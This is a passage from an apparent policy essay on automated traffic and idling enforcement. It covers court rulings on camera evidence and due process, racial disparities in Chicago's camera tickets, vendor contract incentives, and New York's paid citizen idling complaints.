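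In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court interpreted a state law that allowed a city's agent to "review" the pictures. It held that a vendor may sort them under the city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer decides whether there is probable cause and issues the ticket. Three justices reasoned more simply that only the officer's final decision mattered, not the details of the vendor's work.

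Earlier, in October 2014, a Florida appeals court struck down the ticketing procedure in Hollywood, near Miami, where the vendor had more control. According to *New Red Light Camera Case Stops More than Just Traffic*, a summary by the law firm Rumberger, vendors could have no more control than the statute expressly gave them, and the remedy was to dismiss the tickets.

The *Jimenez* rule requires a person to decide but sets no standard for how well they do it, and the officer's part can be very small. In an Orange County case before Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court, an officer named Cardenas pressed an "accept" button, and the vendor then sent the ticket to the court. The trial judge dismissed the ticket because the vendor had sent it and the statute required an officer to issue it. Even if Cardenas had sent it herself, pressing a button would not have shown how carefully she looked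 at the picture.

The Iowa Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Behm v. Cedar Rapids* (2019). Drivers argued that the city had handed police power to Gatso, the company behind its highway cameras. The court disagreed, because the city had set the enforcement rules in advance and a police officer reviewed each case before a notice went out. But the court also ruled that the city could not make owners liable just because they ignored a notice, and first had to file a case in court.

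These rulings protect drivers from a vendor that issues tickets on its own, but they do much less about cases the vendor discards. Nobody in Aventura's police department saw the non-working database, and New York City's transport department could not tell whether its vendor had rejected the right photographs. Drivers have no reason to complain about a missing ticket, so courts are unlikely to hear about wrongly discarded cases.

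### A machine's reading as evidence

Carmen Goldsmith received a red-light ticket in Inglewood, California, in 2009. The only witness at her trial was a police investigator who had not seen the offence. He explained how the camera system worked and presented photographs, a short video and a data bar showing the date, time, place and how long the light had been red. Goldsmith objected that nobody had properly authenticated this evidence, and that the data bar was hearsay, a statement made outside court by someone she could not question.

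The California Supreme Court ruled against her on both points in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). To authenticate a picture, a party needs enough evidence for a court to find that the picture is what the party says it is, and the investigator's account met that test. California law also presumes that a printed image accurately reproduces the stored one unless the other side offers evidence that it doesn't. The hearsay argument failed because only a person can make a statement in the legal sense, and a machine produced the data bar. For the same reason, Goldsmith had no right to cross-examine anyone as its author.

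The presumption covers only the copying of a file onto paper. It doesn't establish that the camera's clock or the software's conclusion was right. In Goldsmith's case, the judge could see her car and the red light in the pictures. But a judge can't see a speed of 44 mph in a photograph, and a picture of a raised hand may not show whether it holds a phone.

Nott argues that pictures from newer systems should not by themselves count as proof of an offence. She wants courts to ask what conduct the software looks for, whether its map of the lanes is correct, what the human reviewer did, and whether the driver could inspect the evidence. New York's mistaken bus-lane tickets support her point, because an incorrect map led to tickets based on genuine photographs of legally parked cars.

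In August 2025 the committee responsible for evidence rules in US federal courts published proposed Rule 707, which covers output like this. When a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the same reliability tests used for experts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would not bind the state courts and city hearings that handle traffic tickets, but states often copy federal evidence rules.

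### The least a city can offer

The decisions suggest that the Constitution requires fairly little for a small civil fine. Several of the usual protections for drivers come from state law, so another state could leave them out.

| Safeguard | What courts have accepted for a small civil fine | What some places require |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter to the owner with time to respond | A second notice under Chicago's code; 45 days to respond in Colorado |
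| Access to the evidence | Pictures that the owner can dispute | A legible plate and a picture of the surroundings, which federal guidance recommends |
| Neutral hearing | A hearing officer who may decide on paper, with review by a court | A case in the district court in Iowa |
| Human decision | Vendor sorting under the city's rules, followed by a city employee's approval | A trained officer's finding of probable cause in Florida |
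| Burden of proof | The city proves that the owner's car committed the offence | In Missouri, proof beyond a reasonable doubt of who was driving |

The requirement that a human decide whether to issue a ticket has the weakest basis in constitutional law. The Florida court based it on a statute, so legislators could in principle let software issue tickets and leave owners to contest them afterwards. A court would then have to decide whether a hearing after the accusation is enough. For a $90 fine it might well be, provided that nobody has to pay before the hearing.

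### Where the Constitution stops

All these safeguards bind only governments. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking life, liberty or property without due process. Cities and counties count as parts of the state, but neighbours, shops and private landlords don't. Lawyers call this the state-action limit.

Two US Supreme Court cases show when a private party can be sued under the Constitution. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), a warehouse threatened to sell an evicted woman's belongings to cover its storage charges. New York law allowed the sale, but no official would take part in it, so she had no due process claim against the warehouse. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), a creditor got a court clerk to issue an order against a debtor's property and a sheriff to carry it out. The debtor could sue under the Constitution because the creditor had acted together with officials.

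A private landlord who has a towing company remove a car from the car park is usually in the same legal position as the warehouse. The tenant may have other remedies, such as the lease or a state towing law, but can't demand the notice and neutral hearing that Chicago had to offer. The tenant has a much stronger case if the landlord asks a sheriff to seize the car.

Some small actors are governments. A village of 400 people that asks a coding agent to build a speed camera must meet the same constitutional standards as Chicago. It would also need authority from its state and an ordinance that avoids the mistakes that made St. Louis and St. Peters lose in court. A public housing authority is in a similar position. The US Supreme Court has let such authorities evict tenants for a guest's misconduct, and Easterbrook cited that decision to justify fining car owners. A tenant could face eviction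 over a visitor's conduct recorded on camera, but would be entitled to notice and a hearing first.

### A resident's clip at the police station

Suppose a resident uses a coding agent to build a camera and records a car in a 25 mph zone. The software estimates the car's speed at nearly 45 mph. The resident emails the clip to the police and says the driver is Dave, who lives at number 12.

The police can normally look at the clip without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment doesn't cover searches by private people, and since *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court has let the government use material that a private person obtained without official help. If an officer had asked the resident to point the camera at Dave's house, a court might treat the resident as the government's agent. Judges generally consider whether the police knew about and encouraged the search, and whether the private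 person was trying to help the police.

The police probably can't turn the clip into a camera ticket, because statutes and ordinances create owner liability for official programmes, and the resident's camera isn't part of one. In an ordinary speeding case, the prosecution would have to prove that Dave was driving, and a picture of the back of the car would not prove that. The resident's email is a person's statement, unlike the data bar in Goldsmith's case, so the resident would normally have to come to court and answer questions about how he recognised Dave.

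A court would then want to know whether the clip is genuine. The resident could testify about where the camera was, how its clock was set and who had access to the file. He should have kept the original recording, because a cropped clip might leave out an ambulance coming up behind the car.

The speed is harder to prove. At 30 frames a second, the program counted 15 frames while the car crossed a marked 10-metre stretch, which gives 44.7 mph. If the true count was 17 frames, the speed was 39.5 mph. If the marks were also nine metres apart instead of 10, it was about 35.5 mph. The resident's figure is unreliable, but even with both corrections the car was at least 10 mph over the limit. A careful prosecutor would claim only the lowest speed and bring evidence of the distance between the marks.

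The defence could reasonably ask for the exact version of the program that ran that day. The resident might be unable to provide it if an agent has rewritten the program every weekend since without saving the old versions. An agent can keep a dated copy of every version, a log of tests and a hash of each recording (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), but the resident would need to set this up before the incident.

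Clips that show the whole event are much easier to use as evidence. If the camera had recorded somebody breaking a car window, the court could watch it happen and would hardly need the software's conclusion. The same device might give a resident excellent evidence of a burglary but poor evidence of speeding.

An officer might park on the street the next morning with a radar gun. Any ticket would rest on the officer's own reading, so no court would examine the resident's camera, even though the police went there because of its clip. A court also wouldn't examine the camera if an officer knocked on Dave's door to warn him, since a warning takes nothing from him that would entitle him to a hearing. Due process mainly protects people when they are punished, but a wrong flag can bring the police to someone's home well before that.

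### Questions still before the courts

Florida's red-light camera law may be the next to be struck down. In March 2026 Judge Steven DeLuca of Broward County dismissed a ticket against Kayla McFadden and found that the law unconstitutionally shifts the burden of proof to vehicle owners. He wrote that "the actual violator is never identified" (quoted in Mid Bay News, *This Bombshell Ruling Could End Red Light Cameras in Florida*). He considered these cases quasi-criminal and noted that ignoring a citation can eventually lead to misdemeanour charges.

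His order decides only McFadden's case. According to News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026), the dispute is about who must prove who was driving. A higher court could see the law as closer to Chicago's than to St. Louis's. A decision of Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court quotes the statute as making the owner "responsible and liable for paying" unless an exception applies, and notes that it adds no points to the owner's licence. But Florida requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt at hearings on traffic infractions, which Chicago did not. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet, and I expect one would find the case close.

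Florida's local governments have reacted in opposite ways. Okaloosa County's commissioners cited DeLuca's order when they voted 4–1 to ban cameras on county roads, although Get The Coast's *Okaloosa Commissioners ban red light, speed cameras on county roads* says those roads had none. Orange County's commissioners voted unanimously in June to extend their programme for ten years (Lindsay, 2026, *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years*). McFadden's lawyer says a typical appeal takes about a year, and Orlando alone issued 60,000 red-light citations in the year to June 2026 (Rodriguez and Holmes, 2026, *Orlando considers extending red light camera program through 2027*). Owners will therefore pay many fines before they learn whether the law was valid.

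Judges also disagree about police searches of plate-reader records. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, threw out evidence from a deputy who had searched for a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. In November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, found her reasoning unpersuasive and allowed similar evidence, on the grounds that drivers on public roads can't expect their movements to be private (Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). A California judge took much the same view of San Jose's network of more than 500 readers, according to Menconi (2026), in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*.

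These cases matter to private builders whose logs end up with the police. Under Lewis's approach, a month of plates recorded from one garage would raise no Fourth Amendment problem. Under Hill's, the number of sightings and the places they cover would matter, so one garage might be acceptable where fifty linked garages were not. Courts would also have to decide how much police help turns those garages into a government system. Merely accepting clips probably would not be enough, but a police department that sends residents a list of plates to watch for, and gets an automatic alert whenever a camera detects one, would have much more trouble arguing that the cameras are private.

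## Who gets the tickets and who gets the money

Courts usually look at one driver's ticket at a time, so they rarely see who ends up paying a city's camera fines. In 2022 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, analysed millions of Chicago's tickets and found that households in majority-Black and majority-Hispanic ZIP codes got them at around twice the rate of households in white areas. A 2024 study found that the city's speed cameras ticketed Black and white drivers almost in proportion to their numbers on the road. Both findings can be true because ProPublica compared households by ZIP code, while the 2024 study compared ticketed drivers with the drivers on the road.

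### Chicago's tickets by neighbourhood

ProPublica obtained Chicago's ticket database, which includes the ZIP code on each car's registration. For each ZIP code, it divided the number of tickets by the number of households, because nobody had a reliable count of drivers or cars for the period. From 2015 through 2019, Chicago residents got about 3.1 million camera tickets. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27 percent of the households and 38 percent of the tickets, or about four tickets per household over the five years. Majority-Hispanic ZIP codes got more than three per household, and majority-white ones fewer than two.

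The gap widened in 2020, when the ticketing rate in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white ones. ProPublica links this to the pandemic, because Black and Latino workers were less likely to have jobs they could do from home.

The city had hired two researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago to study the same question. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, Sutton and Tilahun (2022) analysed about 2.7 million tickets that 438 cameras issued to Chicago residents from 2016 through 2019. They compared census tracts, which are smaller than ZIP codes, and their models allowed for the number of nearby cameras, income, road density, access to grocery stores and the number of ride-hailing trips by drivers who lived there. Majority-Black tracts had the highest ticket rates, followed by majority-Latino tracts.

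The city did not put more cameras in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, so the number of cameras does not explain the disparity in tickets. Sutton and Tilahun found no significant difference in the number of cameras close by, and ProPublica found that the city had spread them roughly evenly.

### Tickets compared with who was driving

Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) compared tickets with the drivers on each road rather than the residents of each neighbourhood. They estimated the racial mix of drivers on a road using phone location data from about 46 million trips in the Chicago region and the census areas where the phones' owners lived. Tilahun also worked on this study.

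The main result comes from *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, by Xu, Levinson and colleagues. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54 percent of speed camera tickets and about 70 percent of police stops. Where half the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for about half of the camera tickets and less than 20 percent of the stops.

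A Black driver on such a road was about 1.2 times as likely as another driver to get a camera ticket (54/46) and 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police (70/30). "Unbiased" therefore slightly overstates how even-handed the cameras are, but the difference between them and the police is large. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* quotes Tilahun as saying that the reason for the small excess in camera tickets isn't clear, and that it might come from something the researchers didn't examine, such as drivers' ages.

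The method may make cameras look slightly fairer than they are. Camera tickets, unlike police reports, don't record the driver's race, so the researchers estimated it from the census tract to which the city mailed the ticket. If a tract is half Black and all ten of its tickets go to Black drivers, the method counts only five as going to Black drivers. Chicago is so segregated that many tracts are mostly one race. This limits the error, which is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 54 and 70 percent.

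Cameras can treat all drivers alike while one neighbourhood gets most of the tickets. In an invented example, neighbourhoods A and B have the same number of households, and each has one camera that 10,000 cars pass every day. At each camera, nine in ten drivers are locals and the rest come from the other neighbourhood. A's camera is on a wide, fast road where 2 percent of drivers speed, and B's is on a narrow street where 0.1 percent do.

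| | Tickets a day | To residents of A | To residents of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in A | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Camera in B | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 210 | 181 | 29 |

At each camera, the tickets match the mix of drivers exactly. But households in A get more than six times as many tickets as households in B.

A city that wants to replace police stops with cameras should care most about the comparison on the road, which favours cameras. Studies of who gets the bills matter more to a city that is choosing where to put cameras and how much to fine.

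### Roads, camera sites and late fees

Chicago has two real cameras much like those, both on roads with a 30 mph limit. One is on West 127th Street in West Pullman, a majority-Black neighbourhood, on a busy four-lane road next to a fenced-in steel plant. In 2020 it issued 22,389 tickets, at $100 each, for driving at least 11 mph over the limit. The other is beside a park in a whiter and richer area, on a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue where drivers have to steer around a concrete island and over bright crosswalks. It issued five of these tickets that year.

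ProPublica found the same pattern across the city's park cameras. The ten sites that issued the most of these $100 tickets were all on four-lane roads, and six were in majority-Black census tracts. Of the ten that issued the fewest, eight were on two-lane streets and two were in majority-Black tracts. The neighbourhoods around the busiest cameras were also less than half as densely populated. People drive faster where there is less traffic and nobody is crossing the road.

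Sutton and Tilahun found that red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up about 13 percent of the city's cameras but issued 31 percent of red-light tickets. They also found that Black neighbourhoods had a disproportionate share of these cameras.

The choice of which sites qualify for speed cameras can also change who pays. Chicago allows them only near schools and parks, and they run only while the school or park is open. School cameras made up 41 percent of the speed cameras but issued 20 percent of the tickets, so the average park camera issued nearly three times as many as the average school camera. In majority-Latino areas, 71 percent of the speed cameras were at schools, which probably explains why cameras in those areas ticketed a smaller share of passing cars.

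Another possible cause is that some people have to drive more. Black Chicagoans have longer commutes, and people in neighbourhoods without a grocery store drive elsewhere to shop.

Placement matters because enforcement covers a small part of any city. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* examined police speeding stops in ten American cities. Areas with 10 percent of the residents accounted for 56 to 76 percent of the stops. The disparities didn't consistently fall on one group, and a small change in where police enforced the limit could create a large disparity.

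Late fees are a separate problem because they don't depend on how anyone drove. In Chicago a $100 ticket could grow to $244 and a $35 ticket to $85. Low-income residents incurred extra fees on 46 percent of their tickets, compared with 17 percent for upper-income residents. If every late $100 ticket reached $244, the average bill for the same offence would be about $166 for a low-income resident and $124 for an upper-income one. Sutton and Tilahun estimated that in some tracts camera fines and fees amounted to more than 1 percent of all household income.

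A city can remove this last cause without moving any cameras. Sutton and Tilahun recommended capping late fees, no longer doubling fines for late payment, and scaling fines and fees to what people can afford. The city planned a pilot programme in 2022 that would halve fines for low-income residents, but Planetizen's *Data Shows Chicago Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding Crashes* (2025) describes the discount as a former policy that the city could bring back. Illinois ended licence suspensions for unpaid tickets, including camera tickets.

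Road design is harder to change, and wide roads lead to crashes as well as tickets. Black Chicagoans died in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, according to a 2017 city report, so removing cameras from wide roads in Black neighbourhoods could leave the same people less safe. Narrowing the roads would reduce both crashes and tickets. Mayor Lori Lightfoot's policy chief agreed that this was the ideal, but in the meantime her administration lowered the ticket threshold from 11 to 6 mph over the limit, almost a year after learning of the racial disparities.

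### Tickets are a poor guide to safety

Supporters of a camera that issues many tickets can argue that it must be doing the most good. To check this, Sutton and Tilahun estimated how many injury and fatal crashes each of 101 speed camera sites would have had from 2015 through 2017 without a camera.

They used a method called Empirical Bayes, which corrects for regression to the mean by combining a site's own record with the record of similar roads:

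expected crashes = w × m + (1 − w) × x

Here x is the number of crashes at the site before the camera, m is the average for similar roads and w is the weight given to that average. If a site had nine crashes, similar roads averaged five and w is 0.5, the expected number is seven. If the site then has six crashes with a camera, the estimate is that the camera prevented one crash, not three.

On this basis, the cameras reduced fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15 percent and all injury and fatal crashes by 12 percent, or 204 crashes over three years. About 70 percent of the sites improved. The researchers found little relationship between the number of tickets a camera issued and its effect on safety, and recommended moving or removing cameras that didn't improve safety.

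A city should be careful about acting on results for single sites, though. If 204 crashes were 12 percent of the expected total, that total was about 1,700, or 17 per site, and a 12 percent reduction would leave about 15. With numbers this small, chance alone would make roughly a third of the sites look as if they had not improved, even if every camera worked equally well. That is close to the 30 percent the researchers found. Chance could also hide a modest relationship between tickets and safety.

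Even so, a city shouldn't use ticket counts to decide which cameras to keep. The number of tickets depends on traffic volume and road design, and it falls when a camera deters violations.

### How vendors get paid

Cities usually pay a vendor in one of two ways. Under a flat-fee contract, the city pays a fixed amount per camera each month. Under a per-ticket contract, the vendor gets part of each paid fine.

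Suppose the fine is $100, and a city can choose between paying $4,000 a month for a camera and paying $40 per paid ticket. At 100 paid tickets a month, both options cost $4,000 and leave the city with $6,000. If drivers slow down and the camera produces only 30 paid tickets, the city collects $3,000. With the flat fee, it loses $1,000. With the per-ticket fee, it keeps $1,800, but the vendor's income falls from $4,000 to $1,200.

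A flat fee therefore removes the vendor's reason to want more tickets but gives the city one, because the city needs 40 paid tickets a month to break even. Some contracts try to protect the city by promising that it will never owe more than the fines bring in. Under these contracts, the vendor again has a reason to want more tickets whenever a camera falls below the break-even point.

The Fines and Fees Justice Center asked governments across the country for their camera contracts and examined those it received from 17 jurisdictions. Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Seven Red Flags in ATE Contracts* warns local officials about vendors that:

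- recommend camera sites based on their own analysis, which may favour sites that make money
- have the freedom to change the length of yellow lights
- work under a contract that doesn't say how a violation is determined or require human review
- collect unpaid fines and pass the cost on to drivers
- get paid per citation
- add their own charges to the fine, such as mailing or credit card fees
- require the government to pursue every ticket, which could prevent it from offering payment plans or waiving a fine

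Cities can easily overlook the collection and extra-charge clauses because they make a contract look cheaper by moving costs to drivers. Human review has already been a problem in Buffalo, New York, which ended its school-zone speed cameras after a records request revealed that no human operator was verifying their accuracy.

These clauses show what a vendor or city could gain, not that anyone abused them. The yellow-light warning does have a well-documented parallel in Chicago, though the city was responsible, not the vendor. Chicago's inspector general found in 2014 that, after changing vendors, the city had begun accepting violations where the yellow light lasted 2.9 seconds instead of the required three. The change produced about 77,000 extra tickets, worth $7.7 million.

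### Bribes in Chicago and a windfall in New Miami

Chicago's first red-light camera vendor was Redflex, an Australian-owned company. It bribed John Bills, the city official who managed the programme, to help it win the work in 2003 and expand it over the next decade. As the city added cameras, Redflex paid a friend of Bills generously as a consultant, and the friend passed much of the money on to Bills. The contracts brought Redflex about $124 million. The Chicago Tribune began to expose the scheme in 2012, when it reported on the company's relationship with Bills. In 2016 a federal judge sentenced Bills to ten years in prison, and in 2017 Redflex agreed to pay the city $20 million.

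Banning per-ticket payment wouldn't have prevented this, because the bribes bought more cameras. A vendor that earns money from each camera wants the city to install more of them, even if they issue few tickets.

New Miami, an Ohio village of about 2,200 people, started using speed cameras in 2012. The fine was $95, and the vendor took 40 percent. In less than two years the village fined around 33,000 drivers and collected about $3 million. Its share was about $1.8 million, or roughly $800 per resident. Most of the money came from people driving through, so voters had little reason to object.

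A county judge stopped the programme in 2014, finding that the village's hearings denied drivers due process. In 2017 another judge ordered the village to refund about $3 million, more than it had kept after the vendor took its share. The village appealed, and the refunds remained in dispute for years.

Ohio later targeted the money motive with a 2019 law that reduces a town's state funding by the amount it collects in camera fines, except in school zones. Under New Miami's old contract, the village would collect $95 from each paid ticket, lose $95 in state funding and still owe the vendor $38. A village would then run cameras only if it thought they were worth paying for, at least until it had no state funding left to lose.

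### When drivers obey and the money falls

After Chicago installed its first 51 speed cameras in 2013, the number of speeding cars they recorded fell by an average of 43 percent, and by as much as 99 percent at some sites, according to Streetsblog SF's *Study* (2021).

Dallas had 62 red-light cameras, and drivers ran fewer red lights once they knew about them. The city had expected about $14.8 million in fines in the 2008 fiscal year, then cut its forecast to about $6.2 million. In March 2008 it switched off about a quarter of the cameras because they no longer brought in enough to cover their costs. Those cameras may still have been preventing crashes, but the city had no budget for a safety programme that didn't pay for itself.

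Chicago's cameras have brought in more than $1.3 billion since 2003, according to ProPublica. The Illinois Policy Institute, a think tank critical of the cameras, estimated that the speed cameras alone brought in $84.5 million in 2022, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago speed cameras aren't making the city safer; more crashes reported*. By then the lower threshold had made more drivers subject to fines. Lightfoot's administration said it made the change because traffic deaths had risen, but she had proposed it as part of the city budget, and even the Active Transportation Alliance, which supports camera enforcement, suspected it was more about revenue.

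The Fines and Fees Justice Center recommends spending fines only on one-time expenses, so that no salary or service depends on next year's fines. This wouldn't have helped Dallas, which needed the fines to run the cameras. A city can avoid that problem by paying for the cameras from its ordinary road-safety budget.

### Paying residents to report idling trucks

New York City pays private individuals for evidence that leads to a fine, so it is the closest test of what happens when small actors can profit from enforcement. The city has prohibited most vehicles from idling for more than three minutes since the early 1970s. It rarely enforced the law until 2018, when the City Council required the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) to set up the Citizens Air Complaint Program.

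A resident who films a truck or bus and uploads the video receives 25 percent of the fine if the city's hearing office upholds the case and the company pays. Fines start at $350, so the smallest payment is $87.50. The share is 50 percent if DEP lets the resident pursue the case alone. Residents can't report passenger cars, so the fines mostly fall on companies rather than poor drivers.

Paying people to report idling vehicles greatly increased enforcement. The Brooklyn Rail (2025) reports that members of the public started about 99.9 percent of idling summonses in 2024. Complaints rose from 49,000 in 2022 to 124,000 in 2024, according to WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*. The city had received 62,680 by 21 May 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling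 Fines* (2026). At that pace, it would receive about 162,000 by the end of the year.

The two highest earners have made $895,737 and $748,825. Earning the first total at $87.50 per complaint would take more than 10,000 successful complaints, though the real number is lower because repeat offenders pay larger fines. NYC DEP's *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023* lists 72,053 summonses and about $38 million in penalties, an average of roughly $530 per summons. A quarter of that average is about $130, for a few minutes of filming and some paperwork.

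Most of the complaints seem to be accurate. *Watchdog* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the hearing office finds companies in violation 90 percent of the time. But this figure comes from a programme with strict evidence rules (NYC DEP, *Citizens Air Complaint Program*). The video must show the date and time and last slightly longer than the legal limit, and the engine must be audible unless exhaust smoke is visible. At least two reviewers, including a supervisor, check each submission. In *A Lethal Threat to New York City's Air and Citizen Enforcement* (Streetsblog NYC, 2024), a participant writes that ten of their first eleven complaints were rejected.

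The agency has kept tightening the rules. In October 2022 it began requiring the video to show the front, back and pavement side of the vehicle where practicable. Since November 2023 the video must also show the licence plate and the company's name. Since January 2025, a complaint about idling beside a school or park has had to show the school or park, and should show its sign. These changes also make the work hard to automate, because a fixed camera can't film a truck from all the required sides.

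A coding agent could still do much of the rest. DEP asks complainants to look up a company's earlier offences and can't charge a repeat offence without that information. Fines go up to $2,000, so finding the earlier cases can raise the complainant's payment from $87.50 to as much as $500. An agent could search the city's public records for every plate in seconds, and could warn its user that a video is too short before it's uploaded.

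### Where the idling complaints come from

In 2024 Rohit Aggarwala, then the head of DEP, testified that most complaints came from central Manhattan and the wealthier parts of Brooklyn and western Queens. The Footprint's *NYC's Air Quality Complaint Program Only Accepts Complaints in English* quotes him as saying the complaint programme "has essentially done nothing to improve air quality" in many of the neighbourhoods with the most pollution. According to citymeetings.nyc's *CACP's failure to improve air quality in environmental justice communities* (2024), the agency's air inspectors were spending most of their time processing residents' complaints, which drew them away from poorer areas.

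Chris Hartmann, a public health professor who files complaints himself, disputes this. He told the City Council that 26 percent of complaints came from disadvantaged areas, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Chris Hartman* (2025). That share is about proportionate if those areas have a quarter of the city's idling trucks and low if they have half, but neither side seems to have measured how much of the idling happens there.

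Complaints could cluster in richer areas for several reasons. Central Manhattan has many delivery trucks close together, so someone filming for money can find more of them in an hour. The portal accepted complaints only in English, although one in four residents isn't proficient in it. And some people report what bothers them. Hartmann told The Nation's Health that his complaints increased in 2021 because a bus kept idling across the street from his community garden. He said the company's behaviour improved once the fines began.

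### The fight over the payments

The bus industry has sued to end the programme. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in May, the American Bus Association objects that the city dismisses summonses against its own vehicles and the public transit authority's buses, while private companies pay. This seems the association's best point, since the city collects the fines and has exempted itself from them.

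The association also objects that summonses can arrive months or years later, too late for a company to investigate. California's 15-day limit for speed camera notices avoids this problem. DEP has tried to address part of the objection by letting accused companies see the videos online (Meyer, 2024, *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators*). The association's claim that the system requires no verification is hard to reconcile with the two reviewers and the hearing.

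Academy, a large bus operator, paid about $241,500 for cases heard between January 2020 and March 2025, and by March 2026 its total exposure had reached about $768,000. In a survey of the association's members, about 35 percent of those who operate in New York said they had reduced their trips there. Companies that hope to end the programme have a reason to answer yes, so the true figure may be lower. *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the state's trucking association filed its own lawsuit in July.

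Companies can also delay paying by postponing their hearings, and they don't need to give a reason. The typical wait for a hearing is at least 15 months. Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, found that 19 percent of the hearings scheduled for one month this summer had already been postponed. One tour bus operator had 1,429 postponed cases pending, worth nearly $1 million. The hearing office says it applies the same rules to everyone. Even so, a New York bus company can postpone its hearing for a year or more, while a Chicago driver who pays late can owe more than twice the fine.

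*'Pay-to-Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (Meyer, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would ban the payments to residents. In the City Council, one bill would raise the maximum fines and another would reduce residents' share and add exemptions. James Gennaro, who sponsored the second bill, told WDEF that "the days of the six-figure bounty hunters are over". The Council postponed a June hearing on both bills until October.

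A 2024 proposal would have cut the witness's share of each fine from 25 to 12.5 percent, while another would have raised the minimum fine from $350 to $1,000. Together, they would have increased the smallest payment to a witness from $87.50 to $125. A yearly cap on what one person can earn would limit the business more directly, but the city would also lose some of its most productive witnesses.

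### Small actors who would profit

The small actors with a money motive are those who can charge the person flagged, or sell the flag to somebody who can.

Coding agents change the incentives for ticketing in two ways, most clearly in small towns. They make it more profitable to ticket for revenue. New Miami kept $57 of each $95 fine after paying its vendor. If the village had built its own system, it could have kept nearly all of the fine, so each ticket would have been worth about two thirds more. Coding agents also make it easier for an honest town to run cameras without relying on fines. Dallas switched off cameras that didn't cover their costs, while a town with a $400 device could leave it running for years without issuing a ticket.

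A towing company has a stronger motive to ignore mistakes. Suppose it charges $200 per car, each tow costs it $80, and it refunds the fee only to drivers who successfully complain. If 20 percent of wrongly towed drivers get their money back, a wrong tow still brings in an average of $160, for a profit of $80. Wrong tows stay profitable until 60 percent of the drivers get refunds. If the company had to pay successful complainants $400, double the fee, wrong tows would lose money once more than 30 percent of the drivers succeeded.

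Homeowners' associations and landlords fall in between. An association's fines go into a shared budget, so each board member gains very little from a fine, and homeowners can vote the board out. A landlord who charges tenants for parking violations keeps the money, and one who wants a tenant to leave may care more about the record of violations than the money.

The maker of a popular app could also become a new kind of vendor. If it charged a towing company for each car its users reported, its income would depend on the number of reports, as a camera vendor's income depends on the number of tickets under a per-ticket contract. Many of the seven warnings would apply, but no council would review the contract.

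### Where homemade cameras would go

Three things could decide where people put homemade cameras. Richer people may install more of them, as with plate readers in low-crime neighbourhoods. People on dangerous streets may want evidence to show the council. Others may install a camera because they are angry with a neighbour.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by counting homemade devices per household in each small census area and comparing the results with household income, injury crashes on local roads and earlier complaints about parking, noise or neighbours. If cameras follow wealth, richer areas should have more of them than poorer areas with the same crash record. If they follow risk, areas with more crashes should have more cameras than safer areas with similar incomes. A link with complaints would be harder to interpret, because people also complain about dangerous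 streets.

The cameras' own records would help show whether an owner is acting on a grievance. Suppose one neighbour's car accounts for 2 percent of the traffic and 30 percent of the clips the owner saves. If an independent speed sensor shows that this driver commits about 30 percent of the speeding, the owner is probably recording fairly. If the driver's share is closer to 2 percent, the owner is probably singling out the neighbour.

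To judge the effect on race, researchers would need both of the comparisons from Chicago. They would need to compare the flagged cars with all the cars that passed, to see whether a system treats drivers on that street alike, and to add up the flags by where the drivers live. Each camera could treat all passing drivers alike while most of the flags in a town went to people who drive into its richest neighbourhood for work.

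Finding the devices is the main difficulty, because nobody registers them. If one household in 100 had one, researchers would need to ask about 20,000 households to find 200. Volunteer projects that share their data would be easier to study, but their members probably care more about road safety than the average owner does.

New York's idling programme could provide an answer sooner. Researchers could pick a few hundred blocks at random in rich and poor neighbourhoods, count the idling trucks at random times, and compare the counts with the complaints from those blocks. If an idling truck in a poor neighbourhood is much less likely to draw a complaint than one in a rich neighbourhood, paid private enforcement follows wealth or convenience more than pollution. The city could then offer a larger share of the fine for complaints from the neglected blocks and see whether more people go there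 to film trucks.

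## Which rules reach a private person who builds a monitoring system

In July 2023 somebody put up a box of free books that looked like a speed camera beside McComas Avenue in Kensington, a suburb in Montgomery County, Maryland. It had official-looking signs but no camera inside. Matthew Fairbank, who lives on the street, watched from his porch as drivers braked for it. In his three years there he had never seen people slow down in front of his house, according to WTOP's *Montgomery Co. forces the removal of a little library* (2023). The county had the box removed within days.

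### The rule that the book box broke

The police told reporters that "The 'camera' is not a camera" and that the street was not an approved site for one, according to The MoCo Show's *Fake Speed Camera Removed From MoCo Neighborhood* (2023). The county's transport department came to remove the box, citing a general rule against putting unauthorised signs or objects in the public right of way, the strip of public land along a road. WUSA9 reports that the county also ruled out moving the box to a front yard without a permit.

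A working camera in the same box would have broken the same rule, but one on Fairbank's porch or behind his window would probably have broken none. The county could act quickly because the box stood on public land in plain view. A homemade camera is usually neither on public land nor in plain view.

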